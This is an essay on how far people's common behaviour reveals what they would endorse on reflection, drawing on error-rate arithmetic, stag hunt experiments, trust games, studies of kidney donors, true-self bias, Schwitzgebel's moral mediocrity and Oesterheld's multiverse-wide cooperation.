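After the students in Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer's study discussed the ethics of eating meat, they bought a little less of it but still made most of their usual meat purchases. In many other choices, too, most people take the easy or selfish option and a few do better. An act can be rare because few people would endorse it, or because many would endorse it but few manage to do it. The rarity of better behaviour therefore doesn't show that most people would, after careful reflection, want to carry on as they are.

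### The case for trusting common behaviour

It is easy to give a false answer in a survey, but few people could keep up a pretence through years of purchases, especially when nobody is watching. Someone who has spent her own money on meat every week for twenty years wants something she gets from meat.

Mistakes may also cancel out. Suppose that 101 people would all prefer the same one of two options on reflection, but each has a 40% chance of choosing the other by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 98% chance that the majority will choose the option they would all prefer. The Marquis de Condorcet published this kind of argument about juries in 1785. It also applies to one person who faces the same choice 101 times.

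The argument works only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. With an error rate of 60%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding more people makes it even more likely to be wrong. We can't infer the error rate from the choices alone. If 60% of workers spend their spare income and 40% save it, they may all ideally want to spend and err 40% of the time, or all ideally want to save and err 60% of the time.

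Error rates above one half are realistic. In an example from Beshears and colleagues, almost none of the workers who planned to save more did so.

Mistakes are often shared, too. Pharmacists seldom pay extra for branded painkillers, and the shoppers who do may all have seen the same advertisements. Suppose a misleading campaign has a 30% chance of reaching everyone, and raises the error rate from 30% to 60% if it does. The average error rate is then 39%, slightly better than in the first example. But the majority of 101 people is now right only about 71% of the time, because it is nearly always wrong when the campaign succeeds, and asking a million people would not improve this.

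The point about effort and expense also applies less widely than it seems. A person can go for years without donating or enrolling in a savings plan and have no firm preference about either, because doing nothing takes no effort. The rarer act usually takes more effort or money. If a woman gives a tenth of her income to charity and her neighbours have never considered doing so, we can be more confident that she wanted to give than that they would reject the idea.

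### How many people endorse a rare act

Suppose that 9% of people perform some better act, such as giving away a tenth of their income. Let *E* be the share of all people who would endorse the act on informed reflection, and let *m* be the share of those endorsers who manage to perform it. Suppose also that 2% of the people who would not endorse the act perform it anyway, perhaps to impress their friends. Then:

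0.09 = *E* × *m* + (1 − *E*) × 0.02

Solving for *E* gives:

*E* = 0.07 / (*m* − 0.02)

The table shows how much the answer depends on *m*.

| Endorsers who manage to act | People who endorse the act | Endorsers among the people who do not act |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.5% | 87% |
| 20% | 39% | 34% |
| 50% | 15% | 8% |
| 100% | 7% | 0% |

In every row, exactly 9% of people perform the act, so we cannot tell from its prevalence which row is correct. Between 79% and 97% of the people who act are endorsers, depending on the row. This range assumes that 2% of people who would not endorse the act perform it anyway. If 9% of them did, it would be possible that nobody endorses the act.

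Researchers could try to find out how many people endorse the act by making it easier, but they would learn little from a modest improvement. Suppose a reform doubles the share of endorsers who manage to act. The share of people who perform the act would rise from 9% to about 18% if 87.5% of people endorse it, and to about 16% if 15% do. A campaigner who doubled donations could not tell from that whether most people agreed with her.

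Removing nearly every obstacle would be much more informative, because about 88% of people would then act in the first case and still only 16% in the second. This holds only as long as the reform doesn't put pressure on people who wouldn't endorse the act. Automatic enrolment in a savings plan, for instance, also retains workers who never get round to opting out.

### When everyone hunts hare

In the cases so far, people fail to act on what they endorse because of their own circumstances or weaknesses. People may also fail to act because they expect others to hold back. Game theorists study this with the *stag hunt*, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters each decide whether to hunt stag or hare. A hunter who goes after hare gets a meal worth 3, whatever the other does. If both hunt stag, each gets a meal worth 4, but one who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

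If a hunter thinks her partner will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 4*p* to her. That beats the 3 she would get from hunting hare only if *p* is above 75%. If each expects the other to hunt hare, both will, and neither can do better by switching alone. Larger groups need even more confidence. If a hunt takes ten people and fails when one drops out, each hunter has to think each of the other nine is about 97% likely to turn up, assuming they decide independently.

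The hunters would all rather hunt stag together, but each can choose only for herself, so they hunt hare every day and eat a worse meal. Someone who watched them for years might conclude that they prefer hare. Thinking harder about their own values would not change what they do, but learning what the others want might. So when we ask what most people would want on reflection, we have to specify whether the others would change too.

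*Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) reports a stag hunt experiment with more than 50,000 people in 125 countries. Each person played with a stranger from the same country. In the American version, each could take $100 or $70. If both took $70, the researchers would donate $400 to fight global warming.

Someone who thinks the donation is worth less than $30 of her own money should take the $100 whatever she expects the stranger to do. Someone who values it at $60 should take the $70 if she thinks the stranger is more than 50% likely to do the same. A person who takes the $100 may care little about the climate, or may care but doubt that the stranger will take the $70.

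Worldwide, 69% took the smaller amount, which Andre and colleagues count as cooperating. The share ranged from 28% in Egypt to about 92% in the most cooperative countries, and was above half in 121 of the 125 countries. Since a donation requires two cooperators, a random pair of Egyptians would produce a donation only 8% of the time (28% of 28%). An observer who saw only the donations would greatly underestimate how many people were willing to contribute.

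The researchers also asked participants how many of 100 people in their country would cooperate. In countries where the average guess was one standard deviation higher, the cooperation rate was 0.57 standard deviations higher. This fits the idea that low expectations discourage people from cooperating. But people may also expect cooperation because they have seen a lot of it, and Andre and colleagues think beliefs and behaviour reinforce each other.

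The 69% figure is weaker evidence than it seems of what people would give up. In 11 countries, the choice was hypothetical. In the other 114, the researchers planned to pay 10% of participants in one randomly chosen country, so each person had roughly a 1 in 1,140 chance that her decision would count. Given those odds, cooperating cost less than three cents on average. However, more cooperative countries also had more blood donors and higher COVID-19 vaccination rates, which suggests that choices in the experiment partly reflect behaviour outside it.

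### What people expect of one another

Low expectations of others matter most when they are wrong. The same team's 2024 paper, *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in which 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. On average, respondents thought only 43% of people in their country would. They clearly underestimated how many others would say yes, but they may not have underestimated how many would pay, since saying yes didn't commit anyone to paying.

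Trust games provide evidence about behaviour that costs people money. *Understanding the norm of self-interest* (Ylikoski, 2022) reports that 80% to 90% of people who receive money in these games typically honour the sender's trust, but senders expect only 45% to 60% to do so. Suppose a player who trusts a stranger doubles her stake if he honours her trust and loses it if he doesn't. If she only wants money, she should trust him if she thinks the chance that he will honour her trust is above 50%. If she puts it at 45%, she will keep her stake, and an observer could easily mistake her pessimism for a lack of interest in cooperating.

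This pessimism can last because people learn more from trusting than from refusing to trust. Players remember losing money to someone they trusted, but they never find out that someone they refused to trust was honest. Contracts have a similar effect, because when a business partner keeps his word, people can attribute it to the contract.

The psychologist Dale Miller proposed in 1999 that there is also a *norm of self-interest*. On his account, people believe that material gain mainly drives others, and come to feel that it should drive them too. For example, people expect payment to attract many more blood donors, but say it would hardly affect their own decision to donate. They treat their own unselfish reasons as unusual, although most other people claim to have them too.

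Miller thinks this belief is partly self-fulfilling. Someone who expects others to be selfish has less reason to cooperate, and if she refuses, she confirms their low expectations of her. She may also worry that an unselfish act will look foolish or suspicious, so she avoids it or finds a selfish excuse for it. Charities raise more money when they offer donors a small product, such as a candle. Miller and his colleagues suggest that the candle lets people help while appearing to make a purchase. If so, some people hide their concern for others and look more selfish than they are.

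The candle effect is weak evidence for this, because it has other explanations. One team attributed it to people's wish to avoid inconsistency between their acts and beliefs. Another found that suggesting an amount to donate worked about as well as offering a gift, so people may just be using the gift as a guide to how much to give. Ylikoski points out that these results remove some of the support for Miller's theory but don't refute it.

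Nicholas Epley and David Dunning's findings from 2000 are harder to reconcile with it. They asked people to predict how they and their peers would behave in situations that called for generosity or moral conduct, and compared the predictions with what people did. Participants were fairly accurate about their peers but too optimistic about themselves. People who say that payment would not affect whether they gave blood may be making the same mistake. Epley and Dunning suggest that people overestimate others' selfishness mainly when the personal consequences are remote, as they often are in surveys about policy, rather than immediate, as they were in Epley and Dunning's own studies.

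If people underestimate how much others care, correcting their beliefs could allow more of those who endorse a rare act to perform it. If they overestimate how well they themselves would behave, adding up their self-reports will exaggerate the number of endorsers. Ylikoski proposes testing Miller's theory by persuading people that unselfish motives are common and seeing whether they act less selfishly. He warns that the result may be hard to interpret, because changing one belief may have little effect while fear of exploitation and bad experiences still support the norm.

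### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Another approach is to study the few people who do act better. If they want the same things as everyone else and merely face fewer obstacles, their behaviour is a good guide to what others would endorse, but it may not be if their motives are unusual.

In 2014, Abigail Marsh and her colleagues published a study comparing 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 20 people who had not donated. On average, the donors had a larger right amygdala, a part of the brain involved in responding to fear, and it reacted more strongly to frightened faces. In 2017, the team reported an experiment in which donors and non-donors chose between keeping money and sharing it with people ranging from close friends to strangers. Most people share much less as the other person becomes more socially distant. The donors' generosity fell much less steeply, although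 both groups treated people close to them similarly.

These results suggest that the donors differ in motive and not just in opportunity. The difference seems to be in how far their concern extends, since most people already care about their friends' welfare. But the groups were small, and the researchers studied donors after their operations, when giving a kidney may already have changed how the donors thought about strangers.

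Circumstances probably matter as well. Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz and Marsh found in 2014 that donating a kidney to a stranger was more common in American states where people reported greater well-being. Happier people may be more generous, or they may find it easier to take time off and recover from surgery. Comparing states can't distinguish between these explanations.

Even a clear difference in motive would not show what everyone else would want on reflection. A man who feels little for strangers might think about kidney failure, learn how safe the operation is and wish he cared more, like the smoker who wishes she wanted to quit. Or he might understand all this and be content to keep both kidneys. We cannot tell which from a scan that shows a weak response to frightened faces. Researchers would learn more by giving ordinary people full information, paid leave and time to think, and then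 seeing how many volunteered.

Kidney donation is also an extreme case because it requires an operation, unlike giving a tenth of one's income to charity or not eating meat. The motives that set kidney donors apart may have little to do with why some people give to charity and others do not.

### Reading goodness into other people

People who hope that most others would endorse the better act should also be wary of their own judgement. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers are more likely to see someone's "true self" in conduct they consider good than in conduct they consider bad, so what they see depends partly on their own values. When a man is attracted to other men but believes that acting on it would be wrong, liberals tend to attribute the attraction to his true self, and conservatives the belief.

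FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a 2025 study by Lee and Feldman as a successful replication of the main effect. Changes for the better again seemed to reflect the true self more than changes for the worse, but the effect was smaller, accounting for about 20% of the relevant variance compared with 39% in the original study.

The same tendency may affect judgements about motives. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2015) uses experiments to examine earlier findings that people's views about what someone values, and whether he is weak-willed, depend on whether they approve of what he does. When a worker spends her money, someone who approves of saving may call her weak-willed, while someone who approves of enjoying life while young may think she has overcome an anxious habit of saving.

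Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* discusses how this could affect explanations of helping. In a well-known experiment, trainee priests who were late for an appointment often walked past a man who needed help, while those with time to spare were much more likely to stop. How much time the trainees had explains the kindness as well as it explains the neglect. Yet the commentary predicts that observers will attribute the kindness to the trainees themselves and the neglect to their situation. Its writer reports finding this pattern in his own studies, which he had not yet published.

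This bias would lead us to choose the first row in the arithmetic of rare acts, the one in which nearly everyone endorses the better act and 90% of endorsers fail to perform it. That row may be correct, but our approval of the act is not evidence for it, because the formula has no term for how good the act is. Suppose that 9% of parents disown a child for marrying outside their religion, and that love for the child holds some others back. The same calculation could imply that 87.5% of parents would endorse disowning the child. Most of us would demand strong evidence before believing that, and we should demand equally strong evidence about charity.

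### Aiming for the middle

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offers a less flattering explanation of common behaviour in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* (2019). He argues that most people try to be about as good as their peers, adjusting their behaviour to match what others do instead of following a fixed standard.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues ran a study in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors sometimes take pieces of fossilised wood. The researchers left marked pieces on the paths and varied the signs. When signs said that many past visitors had taken wood, visitors took about 8% of the marked pieces. When signs simply asked people not to take any, they took less than 2%. Telling people that theft was common seems to have made it more acceptable.

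This shows that people respond to what others do, but not that they aim for the middle. A visitor might have followed the crowd because she took its behaviour as a sign that the rule was unimportant. Most people also think they are morally better than average. If they were aiming for average, they could make less effort until they no longer thought so. Perhaps they aim to be slightly better than their peers, or aim for the middle but underestimate how well others behave. Most people would behave about as well as their peers whatever they were aiming for, so the fact that they do is not evidence that they aim for the middle.

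If Schwitzgebel is even partly right, common behaviour is weaker evidence of fixed preferences. Someone who gives 1% of her income in a town where that is normal might give 5% in a more generous town, and neither figure is the amount she would choose regardless of what others did. Copying also undermines the argument that errors cancel, because the behaviour of a hundred people who are all matching one another is closer to one observation than to a hundred.

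The stag hunters would all be glad if everyone changed, but someone who wants to be average may not be, because she has to give more to keep up when her neighbours become more generous. Researchers could distinguish the two by holding a private vote on a rule that would bind everyone, such as a small compulsory contribution to a shared project. People in a stag hunt should vote for the rule, and people who want to stay average while giving little should vote against it. A vote against would still be ambiguous, because people who dislike the project would also oppose the rule.

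Schwitzgebel thinks that aiming to be morally average is somewhat bad, but not terribly bad. He rejects several excuses for it, including that it is unfair to expect more of one person than of her peers, and that she is already doing as much good as she can. If he is right, someone who thought carefully about her excuses might stop relying on them. But his argument is about how people ought to live, so a reader could accept all of it, including that she is open to criticism, and still prefer to be average.

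### Estimating what distant agents value

Caspar Oesterheld faced an unusual version of this problem in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), which is about cooperating with agents whom nobody on Earth will meet. The paper starts with a game in which 20 people each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other players $2, and defecting gives the defector $5. If everyone cooperates, each gets $38, and if everyone defects, each gets $5. A player earns $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do. But Oesterheld argues that if the players think in very similar ways, each should cooperate, because her own decision is evidence that the others will decide the same way.

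He applies this reasoning to civilisations too far apart to affect one another. If the universe is large enough, some distant agents probably reason as we do. If we promote what they value here when doing so takes few resources, we make it more likely that they are promoting what we value there. The argument is controversial, and anyone who accepts it has to estimate what those agents value.

Oesterheld considers whether to use agents' idealised values. He imagines a thirsty woman who asks to drink from a glass without knowing that the water is poisoned. Most people would refuse her, because she would not want the drink if she knew. He is more cautious about idealising values by exposing people to moral arguments. Some arguments are closer to tricks, and the order in which a person hears several good ones may determine which values she ends up with. In principle, he would let agents decide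 how others should idealise their values, but he says that finding out what they would decide seems very difficult.

He also warns against idealising other people until they agree with us. He is tempted to think committed environmentalists would support intervening in nature if they thought more about how wild animals suffer, but they might equally think he would want to leave nature alone if he spent more time admiring it. In his most extreme example, a mother reasons that everyone would put her son before all other children if they knew him as well as she does. Asking whether we would accept the same procedure from someone with different values can help guard against the true-self bias.

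Oesterheld distinguishes *near values*, which concern things close to us, from *far values*, which concern distant ones. For example, a voter may support legalising cannabis and still be unhappy if her daughter smokes it. Oesterheld thinks most people mainly act on their near values. But agents elsewhere can affect only things far away from us, so he looks to people's far values and does not treat everyday selfishness as evidence of what they would ideally want for distant civilisations.

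This makes a good deal of everyday behaviour irrelevant, but it leaves less evidence. Oesterheld cites research on how people think about society in 2050. Participants were more willing to support a policy if they believed it would make future people more caring and moral, while effects on crime or technology mattered less. He treats the findings as tentative, partly because participants may have valued a caring society for the welfare they expected it to bring. He also mentions evidence that people give more weight to moral considerations when they think abstractly, but notes that abstract thinking may only make them more hypocritical.

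He would consider only preferences that guide an agent's actions, moral or not, which excludes some of the values people profess. In a footnote, he lists weakness of will, such as failing to keep to a diet, among the cases in which choices may not reveal preferences. In another, he observes that philosophers often fail to act on their stated views. For instance, ethicists are much more likely than others to condemn eating meat, but differ little, if at all, in how much of it they eat.

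His standard is hard to apply to someone who would endorse an act but almost never manages to do it, because the result depends on what it means for a preference to guide action. The endorsers in the first row of the table meet the standard if it is enough that their preference would prevail without the obstacle, but not if the preference must usually prevail.

Oesterheld's argument also depends on the values of people who reason in the way he recommends. When Douglas Hofstadter ran a game of this kind with 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected, and several of those who cooperated gave reasons other than similarity. Oesterheld thinks that people rarely reason as he recommends in daily life, so those who do are not strongly correlated with the average person. There are too few of them on Earth for a representative survey, so he looks at philosophers, effective altruists (who try to find the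 most effective ways to do good) and people in general. He regards all of this as weak evidence, because the few people who reason this way today may differ from those who adopt the idea later and from those who reach it on other planets.
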